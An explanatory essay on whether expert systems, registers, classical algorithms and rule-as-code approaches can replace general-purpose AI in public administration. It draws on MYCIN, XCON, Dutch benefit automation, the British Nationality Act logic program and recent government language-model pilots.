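# Expert systems, databases and classical algorithms as substitutes for general AI in governance

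## The tools being compared and why the question arises

Public bodies spend much of their time applying rules to cases. A benefits office decides who receives a payment and how much, a licensing department grants or refuses permits, and an electoral office keeps the roll of voters. Each of these is a governance function, meaning a continuing job of a public body. Governments have used computers for parts of these jobs for decades. For most of that time, the computers looked up facts in databases or ran procedures that programmers had written out step by step. Officials can now also use large language models, which produce text in answer to almost any request. The question is how much of the work the older, narrower tools can do without language models, and what a government gains or loses by using only those tools.

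### Five kinds of system

As an example, an invented city gives free bus travel to residents under 18 or at least 65. Its travel office could use any of five kinds of system.

The simplest tool is a classical algorithm, a fixed procedure that people write and that learns nothing from data. Examples include calculating an applicant's age from a date of birth and a matching method that assigns children to schools. The builders of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used the word more strictly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reserves "algorithm" for a procedure that is certain to either find the correct solution in a finite time or report that none exists. Trying every combination on a safe with three dials is an algorithm in this sense, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, a quicker method that may fail. Discussions of government mostly use the looser sense, which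 doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a fixed procedure will carry out a badly drafted policy as reliably as a good one.

A register is an official database of people, firms, property or events that public bodies rely on as a record of fact. The city's address register doesn't make decisions about travel passes, but the other tools in the office use its data, so an out-of-date address can lead to a wrong decision however good the rest of the software is.

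An expert system reaches conclusions in one field by applying written if-then rules to the facts of a case. A knowledge base holds the rules, and a separate rule engine, also called an inference engine, applies them. The system gives the same answer each time to the same facts. Because the rules are separate from the engine, an agency can introduce a new age limit by editing a rule without changing the engine.

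A statistical score is a number, calculated from a person's data, that estimates how likely an outcome is. The travel office might score its pass holders by the chance that they have moved away, using records of people who moved in earlier years. A score of 0.7 does not establish whether a holder is still entitled to a pass. Someone still has to choose the score above which an official writes to the holder or cancels the pass, which is a policy choice.

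The last tool is the general-purpose model, a large language model or similar system that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. The office could use one to read an applicant's letter, translate the reply, summarise a year of complaints or decide the application outright. A model connected to software tools so that it takes a series of actions towards a goal is called an agent. The office could also build a hybrid system, in which a language model extracts the facts from the letter and a rule engine makes the decision.

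"Narrow tool" is the common name for any system that does one kind of task, whether it is built from rules, records, statistics or a specialised learned model. Narrow tools can be complex. For example, nobody wrote the rules of a neural network that only reads number plates from photographs, and few people could explain how it reached a particular reading.

### How a rule engine reaches a decision

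Four rules are enough for the travel pass:

1. If the applicant is a resident and belongs to an eligible age group, then the applicant qualifies for a pass.
2. If the applicant's address on the register is in the city, and the entry is at least six months old, then the applicant is a resident.
3. If the applicant is 65 or over, then the applicant belongs to an eligible age group.
4. If the applicant is under 18, then the applicant belongs to an eligible age group.

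Maria Lind applies on 1 October 2026. She was born on 3 March 1958, and the register has listed her at an address in the city since 12 January 2026.

The engine starts from the question of whether she qualifies and searches for a rule whose "then" part would answer it. Only rule 1 fits. Its two conditions are not among the stored facts, so each becomes a question in turn. Rule 2 would establish that she is a resident, and both of its conditions are matters of record: the address is in the city, and the entry is more than eight months old. Rule 2 succeeds. For the age group the engine tries rule 3, calculates that she is 68, and has no need of rule 4. Both conditions of rule 1 now hold, so she qualifies, and the program can print its reasons:

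- Qualifies for a pass: yes (rule 1).
- Resident: yes (rule 2). City address since 12 January 2026, from the address register.
- Eligible age group: yes (rule 3). Age 68, from date of birth.

If she had moved to the city in July, the printout would show that rule 2 failed on the six-month condition, and she would know which fact to contest.

This method is called backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies whatever rules they satisfy. Both are logically valid, but backward chaining suits an interview because the program requests only the facts needed to answer the open question. If the office had not held Lind's date of birth, the engine would have requested it when it reached rule 3. MYCIN worked this way, and its builders sometimes described it as an evidence-gathering program.

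The reasons take little extra work to produce, since they are a by-product of the search. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and the cause of any failure. When the program asked a physician whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. If the physician typed HOW about an established condition, MYCIN showed the rule that had established it or noted that the physician had supplied the fact.

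According to Scott and colleagues, printing the rules is enough of an explanation only if the rules adequately show why the program acted. This condition matters for a public office because the printout justifies Lind's pass by the rules but contains nothing about why the city chose six months rather than three.

MYCIN's rules also differed from the city's because they recorded the judgement of specialists, and they carried a number for the strength of the evidence. One rule concluded, with a strength of 0.8, that an organism with a certain stain and shape was *Neisseria*. The travel pass needs no such numbers, because the city's regulation defines who qualifies. Many laws, however, contain open-textured terms, which are words whose application to new cases the text does not settle. If the regulation excused late registration for anyone with a "reasonable" explanation, the engine could not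 proceed until a person had decided whether the explanation was reasonable.

### Why expert systems rose and then lost favour

The choice between narrow and general methods is nearly as old as AI research. DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. MYCIN applied the idea to medicine in the early 1970s, advising physicians on antibiotics. The team had first planned a program to monitor prescriptions using the databases of the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology department. They instead built a program in which the physician answered questions, partly because this avoided having to link three computers.

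Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of building expert systems. A knowledge engineer acquired an expert's knowledge, found a way to represent it, and used it to build and explain lines of reasoning. Industry soon wanted expert systems too. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) received orders for combinations of parts that were incompatible or incomplete. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and his associates wrote a rule-based program to do it, which DEC received in 1980 under the name XCON. A university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95 to 98 per cent accurate, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. Companies in many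 industries followed, and researchers in London wrote much of the British Nationality Act as a logic program.

XCON then proved expensive to maintain. Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that it had about 750 rules on delivery and 2,500 a few years later. He judged maintenance to be probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who inherited XCON did not know the language it was written in, and they needed about a year and considerable help from the university before they could run it themselves. DEC eventually trained its own maintainers, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. The need for maintenance did not decline. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed every year, and by some counts the rules reached about 6,000.

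DENDRAL's builders had an easier task because the knowledge needed to interpret its chemical data is fairly static, so they could program it directly into procedures (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986, *Expert Systems*). Benefit and tax rules are probably more like DEC's parts catalogue than like chemistry, since legislatures keep amending them. But a government has less knowledge to extract from experts, because much of what it needs is already in print.

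The other complaint was that expert systems are brittle. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, used the term to mean that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually do not detect their own limits. He did not dispute that MYCIN performed well within its field, where it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists. But if a user entered the cholera bacterium, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. If a user entered bacteria identified after the program was finished, MYCIN returned only "unrecognized response".

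The second failure is much safer because the user can see it. The first could also happen at the travel office. A woman who has lived for years on a canal boat, with no address on the register, would receive a refusal and a list of reasons, though the councillors who passed the rule may never have meant to exclude her. McCarthy conceded that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. A physician would know that cholera needs more than an antibiotic, but someone who gets an automatic refusal in the post is much less able to see what the program left out.

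*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced a set of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue by telephone and found that most had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Missed technical or economic targets did not explain why systems were abandoned, so the decline does not prove that the rules failed. The more significant causes were managerial: users never accepted the system, developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Hype also did damage, since the market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion once forecast. Rule engines remained in use inside ordinary business software, mostly under other names. Gill's survey suggests that staffing and ownership matter at least as much as logic for a government considering an expert system.

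### General-purpose models and general AI

General AI, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above. A travel office can use a general-purpose model today. People easily confuse the two because both contrast with narrow tools and because companies that sell the models often say they are building general AI.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, found the same vagueness in government strategies. Many of them define AI as technology that performs tasks requiring human intelligence, which is broad enough to include systems that do not exist yet. It suggests asking of any proposal what type of AI it involves, whether the system was built for this purpose, and whether it is in use, in development or still a concept. Those are good questions to put to a vendor. However, its account of what the models can do is badly out of date. It said they could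 write a passable high school essay, but by late 2026 the leading models write working software and, as agents, complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours. People dispute whether that amounts to general AI, and settling that would not show how often the models get an eligibility rule right.

There is no agreed general AI to test, so the evidence about government work comes from general-purpose models. If a rule engine calculates a benefit more accurately than a language model, that result is relevant to a benefits office choosing software, but it provides very little evidence about what a society would forgo if nobody built general AI.

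### Two groups asking, and two claims to judge

Administrators want to know which parts of a job they can automate lawfully and cheaply. For them, a language model is one more option alongside a database query or a rule engine. They can decide separately for each task and revise those decisions later.

Writers on AI safety fear that general AI could escape human control or do harm on a very large scale. They ask whether societies could have most of its benefits without building it, and some propose Tool AI, systems that stay under human direction and are never general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. Public administration is a useful test of such systems because so much of it already runs on rules and records. But the test favors them, because staff in a travel office, for example, can list in advance the questions a system must answer. That is not true of a good deal of what people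 hope for from general AI, such as new science.

These discussions mix two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first, sufficiency, is that narrow tools, with officials handling what the tools cannot, do the work well enough that little of value is lost. The second, comparable risk, is that narrow tools can do as much harm as general ones. Sufficiency depends on error rates, costs and the share of cases that fall outside the rules. Comparable risk depends on how many people one faulty system affects, how soon anyone notices, and whether the victims can get the decision reversed. At the extreme, it also depends on dangers that would never arise in a travel office.

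Either claim can hold without the other. If narrow tools are sufficient but just as dangerous as general AI, a government that avoids general AI gives up little and gains little safety. If they are insufficient but much safer, the government has to decide how many slow or missing services the extra safety is worth. The case for doing without general AI is strongest if narrow tools are both sufficient and safer.

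## Dividing a public function into tasks and choosing a tool for each

A single case usually involves several kinds of work, so it is hard to judge whether narrow tools are sufficient for a whole function. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US state of Colorado handles a claim for unemployment benefit. A person who has lost a job explains how it ended, and the former employer automatically receives a form asking for its account. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether the claimant earned enough in a set period and whether the job ended through no fault of the claimant. An undisputed layoff needs little or no investigation. If the accounts conflict, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both sides, and the exchange can take weeks.

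To check the earnings condition, the agency only has to add up recorded wages and compare the total with a threshold. The fault condition may depend on a claimant's passing remark about unsafe staffing. No single tool suits both tasks, so the agency has to choose one for each.

### Nine tasks and four tests

An office can identify its tasks by following real files, including awkward ones, from arrival to decision and noting each point where someone looks something up, works something out or makes a choice. Magesh and colleagues shadowed adjudicators and learned that many kept private banks of questions in spreadsheets, which they searched, copied from and edited for each claim. Reading the regulations would not have revealed that step. Most work in a public office falls into one of nine kinds.

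| Task | Example from a benefits office | Tool to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | Is the child on the population register? | Register |
| Apply a rule | Does a child of 17 qualify? | Rule engine |
| Calculate | How much is the weekly payment? | Classical algorithm |
| Rank | Which claims should inspectors check first? | Sorting rule or statistical score |
| Allocate | Which family gets which nursery place? | Matching algorithm |
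| Read free text | Why did the claimant leave the job? | Language model, with an official checking |
| Interpret an open-textured term | Was it a "good" reason to leave? | An official |
| Draft | A letter explaining a refusal | Template, or a language model if reasons vary widely |
| Talk to the public | A question about a late payment | Search page or menu, then staff or a language model |

Four tests help to decide whether a simple tool is enough. The first is whether the rule is complete, meaning that someone who knew all the facts could reach the answer from the text without using their own judgement. An office can check this by giving two experienced officials the same files. If they agree on the facts but reach different decisions, the rule is incomplete.

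The facts must also be recorded in a form that a program can read. Dutch child benefit mostly meets this test. When parents register a birth, the municipality's data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares the application and lets the parents verify it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that the computer decided 77 per cent of applications in 2014. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case had an international element and the database lacked the data. A child born abroad might have an equally clear entitlement, but the proof was often not in digital form. In other cases the law was too complicated or expensive to put into code.

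Someone must be able to check the answer. An auditor can recalculate a payment and find that it is €12 short. But two careful readers may summarise the same letter differently, and the office can measure only how far they agree. This is a particular problem with language models because a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one.

Someone must be responsible for exceptions and have the time and legal power to depart from the tool's output. The canal-boat resident with no address on the register, for example, needs an official who can accept other proof of where she lives. If nobody has that job, the office should give the tool fewer cases.

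Registers and rules can handle a task that passes all four tests, and a language model would add little. If the rule is complete but the facts exist only in documents, a hybrid system is a better fit, in which a language model extracts the facts and an official confirms them. If the rule is incomplete, an official should decide, though software can still assemble the file. The office has to run the tests separately for different groups, since the same task may pass for someone who has always worked in the country and fail for someone who worked abroad.

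### Why some tasks resist rules

Some rules are incomplete because of the language they use. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture, and his best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought careful drafting could reduce such doubts but never remove them, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. A programmer who adds a line permitting bicycles makes a choice that the legislature left open, and someone will have to make another when electric scooters arrive.

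A legislature may also leave a choice open on purpose. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) contrasts two kinds of law. One has an if/then structure that translates easily into a decision tree. The other sets goals and lists the interests an official must weigh, as when a planning authority balances housing needs against noise and the loss of a historic street. A programmer could assign points to each interest, but would have to choose the numbers because the law does not specify them.

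In other cases the rule is clear but the facts are hard to establish. Colorado's adjudicators deal with accusations such as falling asleep on a night shift. No register records this, so they have to rely on statements from the worker and the employer, which may be vague or contradictory. Language models are most clearly useful here, since they can find the relevant passage in a long statement and detect that the two accounts differ, although they cannot establish which is true.

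Unforeseen events can also overwhelm an office, even if its rules still fit. Magesh and colleagues note that when the pandemic caused a surge in unemployment claims, the share of payments that American agencies made on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent. A rule engine handles large numbers of familiar claims well, but it is brittle with unfamiliar ones, as MYCIN was with cholera.

A language model will usually produce an answer in all four situations, including a plausible reading of "reasonable" for a new kind of case. This weakens the claim that only people can interpret open-textured terms. But part of the problem is authority. The law gives a particular official or court the power to decide what "reasonable" means for a claimant, and a good argument from a model does not transfer that power. A government could change the law to delegate such decisions, but that would be a constitutional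 choice.

### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

Automating a task does not necessarily remove the judgement in it. Bovens and Zouridis describe how Dutch officials once had wide freedom to decide who received a student grant and how much. Officials sometimes gave a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student could pay for his own education after seeing him arrive by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But each automated step needed standard inputs, so the office had to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and from then on the computer decided without officials unless a student objected.

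Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to decide how to define vague terms and which databases to link. For instance, they turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. If a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every student to whom the rule applies, not just those whose files a single caseworker handles.

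Their own article also gives the main reply, that consistency is a form of fairness. A computer applies the same rules whether or not an official sees the applicant arrive by car. Magesh and colleagues make the same point about due process, arguing that a claimant's result should depend on the circumstances of the case and not on which adjudicator handles it. There is some evidence that automation helps. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it for the rest too. An office that automates part of a task without specifying what officials must still decide may therefore do worse than one that divides the work clearly.

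But a system can treat cases consistently only on the facts it records. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could get a lower fine. Under the automated system that followed, this was no longer possible, because the law did not permit it and the collection agency had no means of considering it. Drivers who could not have known the limit were treated the same as everyone else. Bovens and Zouridis regard this rigidity as a new kind of arbitrariness and propose hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when the result is plainly unjust. The consistency argument is strong where the law names all the facts that matter, but much weaker where the system does not record a relevant fact.

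The designers' choices can also become hard to find. Zouridis and colleagues report that in the Dutch child-benefit and income-tax systems, even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which had grown over many years. A rule engine can print a readable list of reasons for a decision only if someone keeps the rules separate from the other code, and many older government systems mix the two.

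### What language models have achieved with text

The Colorado researchers used a language model to help adjudicators write follow-up questions, but not to decide claims. Claimants' data could not leave the agency's computing environment, so the researchers used a small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, and trained it further on 46,000 examples derived from the work of experienced adjudicators. One component suggested topics to raise, and another drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit.

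Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims, using it in some weeks and not in others, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how each had been written. The tool failed in its main aims. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference well within the range of chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. On simple claims it quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing. All eight still rated it useful, so satisfaction ratings alone would have supported buying it.

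Other results were more favourable but rest on little data. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 per cent. They also preferred the drafts adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56 to 26 per cent, so the originals may have been easy to improve on. The tool did seem to improve the work of two adjudicators whose unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues'. The same effect in a larger group would support using models to make treatment more consistent, but two people are too few to establish it. The model was also far weaker than those of late 2026. A current one might do better, although agencies that must keep data in-house will have fewer to choose from.

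Sorting responses to public consultations has gone better. Analysts normally draw up a list of themes and then tag each response with the themes it mentions. Consult, a tool that the British government's Incubator for AI built, drafts the list and, once the policy team has approved it, tags the responses. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output.

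A larger test, in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used a consultation on disability benefits. In total, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, here the share of the tool's tags that were right, with recall, the share of the right tags that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × shared tags / (2 × shared tags + tags only the tool chose + tags only the reviewer chose)

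If Consult chooses themes A and B while the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 when scored against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers averaged 0.710 when scored against each other. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because every reviewer started from Consult's tags and changed the ones they disagreed with. If two people each make a few different changes to the same list, their versions differ more from each other than either does from the original. Consult could therefore outscore the reviewers without being better at tagging.

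The Department for Transport tested a similar tool, CAT, in two ways. According to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), CAT scored 0.93 when researchers corrected its tags but 0.75 when they had tagged the responses without seeing its answers. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the lower score is the better guide to what CAT can do alone. CAT also found only about three-quarters of the themes that people had found, so the department still has people review the list of themes.

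Even so, general-purpose models look worth using for this job. Where the department could measure how well people agreed with each other, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well. Versions that combined language models with older machine-learning methods did worse than language models alone. Mistakes also do limited damage, since a wrong tag slightly changes a total and does not deprive anyone of a benefit. In the disability consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings.

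A mistake matters more when a model answers the public, because the person may act on the reply before any official sees it. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) added GOV.UK Chat to the government's mobile app on 26 March 2026 without publicising it (GDS, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The official launch followed in May, when the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). The chatbot uses the Claude language model to answer questions from official web pages. During an earlier pilot, staff scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand (GDS, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope (Government Transformation, *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*), but this figure measures how often it replied, not how accurate its replies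 were.

The British Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the GOV.UK chatbot after its launch and found it helpful for directing people to information, but suggested that its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) includes groundedness among its criteria, meaning that a reply strictly follows the official material the system has retrieved. A grounded reply can still mislead someone whose circumstances that material does not cover. For now, the evidence supports using such a chatbot to find the right page more than relying on it for a tax decision.

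### An invented example with 10,000 claims

Suppose an office receives 10,000 housing allowance claims a year. The office and all its figures are invented, though the share of claims settled using registers and rules is close to the Dutch figure for child benefit. The share is higher for Dutch income tax, at about 90 per cent of 11 million returns.

| What the claim needs | Claims | Staff minutes per claim | Staff hours |
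|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and rules only | 7,500 | 2 | 250 |
| Someone to read a document | 1,800 | 20 | 600 |
| Someone to use judgement | 700 | 90 | 1,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,900 |

The documents are mostly tenancy agreements and letters from landlords. The judgement cases include people who share a flat and may be "living as a couple", which would reduce the allowance. Judgement cases are 7 per cent of the claims but take 55 per cent of the hours, so the cost of running the office depends heavily on how many there are.

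Suppose the designers have coded "living as a couple" as "two unrelated adults at the same address". The engine then settles 500 claims from flatmates that needed judgement. If staff notice at once and take back these claims, which are one in twenty of the total, the judgement group grows to 1,200 and the workload rises by 39 per cent, to about 2,633 hours.

If nobody notices, the engine decides all 500 in the usual two minutes each. Suppose 200 of the claimants object and each objection takes three hours to resolve. That adds 600 hours, for a total of 2,500, which is 133 hours less than doing the work properly. The office appears to have saved time only because the other 300 did not object, and some of them are receiving less than the law gives them. Staff hours alone will not reveal this error, so the office would need to have someone work through a random sample of automatic decisions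 by hand.

Excessive caution does less harm per claim. If staff read documents for 1,000 claims that the office could have settled from the registers, they work an extra 300 hours and those claimants wait longer, but nobody loses an entitlement.

A language model would help most with the 1,800 claims that involve documents. If it extracted the facts and an official confirmed them in 8 minutes instead of reading for 20, the office would save 360 hours, or 19 per cent of the original total. The office would save nothing if checking took as long as reading, much as editing in Colorado roughly offset the time saved on drafting. Even if the model's output needed no checking, it could save at most the 600 hours spent on reading, and officials would still have 1,050 hours of judgement to do.

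## Turning law into rules a computer can apply

The invented housing office could settle most of its claims automatically only because somebody had already turned the allowance law into rules.

Usually, after a legislature passes a law, each agency or contractor writes its own software from the published text. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 Digital Government Hub report by researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, quotes an American state official who called updating the code in old benefit systems "a scramble". Rules as code is the proposal to publish law or policy in a form that a computer can apply, ideally drafted together with the text, so that every office starts from the same official version.

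### Six steps, using the British Nationality Act

The first step is to choose the provisions. For *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues chose a 1981 act because it was too recent to have case law that would complicate it, and because it depended relatively little on other legislation. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. She left out most of the amendments to other acts, the offences and the decisions left to the minister's discretion. The complete translation had about 500 rules, but the version the group ran had about 150, because the small computers of the time could not hold more. The group tested the complete translation only lightly and never meant it for official use.

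The program's main output was whether a person was a British citizen on a given date. To find the inputs, the group started with that question and replaced each legal concept with the more basic ones that defined it, until they reached facts the act did not define. The program could calculate some of these, such as whether one date came after another, and look up others. The user supplied the rest, though a few needed an expert because they depended on earlier immigration law.

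Vague terms also ended up among the inputs. The act requires some applicants to be of good character but does not define the term. The simplest treatment is to assume the condition holds and attach it to the answer, so the program reports that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An official still has to judge his character, but the printout shows that this is the only question left.

The third step is to write the conditions. Section 1(1) covers most people born in the country. As a first attempt, someone is a British citizen if:

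- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth took place on or after the date the act came into force, and
- on the date of birth, at least one parent was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

The first rule proved incomplete as soon as the group reached section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections. To apply it, the program needs a record of when a person became a citizen and under which subsection, so the group added a date and a section number to the first rule's conclusion. Later sections required bigger changes. Under section 50, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent can therefore change over time, so the group had to revise every rule that mentioned parents.

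Sergot and colleagues concede that programmers would normally consider this kind of trial and error bad practice. They defend it on the grounds that the rules serve as axioms. A mathematician can prove that a theorem follows from axioms, but cannot prove as rigorously that the axioms are the right ones. Similarly, even if a program applies its rules flawlessly, nobody can prove that the rules state the law correctly. People can only check the rules against the law by comparing individual clauses and cases.

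The fourth step is to give each rule a reference to its source, which makes the comparison much easier. The nationality program could print the section behind each conclusion, so a lawyer could check that section without reading the other 70 pages. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a French project with the same aim, a programming language called M++ that is meant to mirror the tax code section by section. A program organised for speed might calculate the same tax, but its maintainers would struggle to find the lines of code that an amendment affects.

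The fifth step is to test the rules on agreed cases. For each case, lawyers and officials write down the facts and the correct decision before anyone runs the program, because people who have seen the program's answer may talk themselves into accepting it. For the travel pass, the cases would include someone who turns 65 on the day of the application, someone who registered an address exactly six months earlier, and someone with no registered address.

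The last step, updating the rules as laws change, never ends. The office edits the affected rules, adds new test cases and reruns the old ones to check whether any other results have changed. It also has to keep the old rules, because a claim about last year usually depends on last year's law. XCON's maintainers had similar work as DEC's parts catalogue changed. The nationality program had only hundreds of rules, yet its builders found that some changes were easy and others required major restructuring, depending largely on whether they had been lucky enough to choose a convenient concept at the start.

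This labour can also improve the law, because a drafter who has to state every condition will find some of the gaps before the law takes effect. When the group demonstrated the program in January 1984, Home Office officials who had helped to draft the act said such a tool could help with drafting. Finding gaps early is the best argument for writing the text and the code together, even if no computer ever decides a case.

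### "Unless" and the treatment of missing facts

Statutes often give a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere. Section 11(1) of the act made certain people British citizens on the day it came into force, "subject to subsection (2)", which excluded some of them. Sergot and colleagues wrote the exclusion as a separate rule, with the conclusion that subsection (2) prevents the person from becoming a citizen. They then added to the main rule the condition that the person is *not* prevented by subsection (2).

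The engine checks whether an exclusion applies by trying every rule and fact that could show that it does. If all of them fail, it treats the exclusion as not applying. Logicians call this negation as failure. It rests on the closed-world assumption that anything the program cannot show to be true is false. This is usually sensible for exceptions, since applicants should not have to disprove every possible ground for exclusion.

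It is much less sensible when the missing fact would help the applicant, such as a registered address for the canal-boat resident.

Section 1(2) of the nationality act is a more intricate example. Under it, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that relies on negation as failure throughout finds no qualifying parent and concludes that the child was not born to one. It then treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, although the law grants it.

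The error comes from treating a failure to show that a parent qualifies as proof that neither parent does. The group's solution was to require someone to establish that neither parent qualifies, which is possible only once both parents have been identified.

| What the office knows about the parents | Negation as failure throughout | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not a citizen | Citizen |
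| One does not qualify, the other is unknown | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Neither qualifies | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |
| One qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |

Writing this rule also exposed a gap in the act. If the parents are found years later and neither qualified, the program would withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this in the act, and the drafters seem not to have anticipated it.

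Robert Kowalski, one of the group, later worked out a general treatment of "unless". Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), uses the minister's power to take citizenship away. Two subsections allow it in certain situations. Another forbids it unless the minister is satisfied that the person's remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. If A is the power to deprive, B the situation and C the minister's being satisfied, the provisions and the rule that replaces them are:

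- A if B.
- Not A, unless C.
- Combined: A if B and C.

The extra condition has to go into every rule that concludes A. This is manageable when the act defines A, because those rules tend to be close together. But the act does not fully define "ordinarily resident", though it provides that people are not ordinarily resident while they are in the country in breach of immigration law, so this exception has to go into every rule that uses the term. Those rules are harder to find in a long statute, and if a programmer misses one, the exception silently fails to apply there.

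Some provisions do not fit this scheme. One relieves the minister of any duty to give reasons for a discretionary decision, and another preserves the jurisdiction of the courts. Neither sets a condition for citizenship, so a program could decide every citizenship question correctly without them. But they govern what may happen to the decision afterwards, and an agency that treated the code as the whole of the law would overlook them.

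Hypothetical conditions could be turned into rules, but the work was tedious. For example, the act refers to someone who would have become a citizen but for having died, a phrase the drafters used to avoid spelling out the separate cases. The group wrote one set of rules for the living and another for people who had met all the other conditions before they died.

### Permit rules in daily use in the Netherlands

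The nationality program was an academic prototype, so it gives little evidence of whether such systems last in an ordinary public office. The Dutch government runs one at scale. People and firms can use its environment and planning portal, the Omgevingsloket, to find out whether an activity such as building or discharging water needs a permit. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) studied 95 of the decision models the portal uses. Each is a set of linked tables that turns answers to questions into a result.

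One of the smallest concerns wind turbines. It determines whether the owner must notify the authorities before construction or whether only general rules apply. There are four yes-or-no inputs:

| Generates electricity | Rotor over 2 metres | In a wind farm of three or more | In the North Sea | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Any | Any | Any | No |
| Any | No | Any | Any | No |
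| Any | Any | Yes | Any | No |
| Any | Any | Any | Yes | No |

In logical notation, with a letter for each column, the duty is:

N = E ∧ R ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬S

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and only one combination creates the duty to notify. A farmer who plans a single electricity-generating turbine on land, with a five-metre rotor, has to notify. If the farmer plans three, they form a wind farm and the table returns "no". The table covers only this duty, and a wind farm may well have other obligations elsewhere in the law.

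A turbine with a small rotor in the North Sea matches two of the "no" rows. This is harmless here because both rows give the same result, but in other tables the matching rows might give different results. The standard that the Dutch models use therefore requires the table's author to specify whether only one row may match, the first matching row applies, all matching rows must agree, or the program collects every result.

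With 16 combinations, a lawyer could check the whole table in a few minutes. Most of the models are larger, averaging about 10 inputs and 66 rules, though sizes vary enormously. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to review one by one but take a computer only moments to run. About 90 per cent of the rules have a single condition, so the typical model is a long chain of simple checks rather than a set of complex nested conditions.

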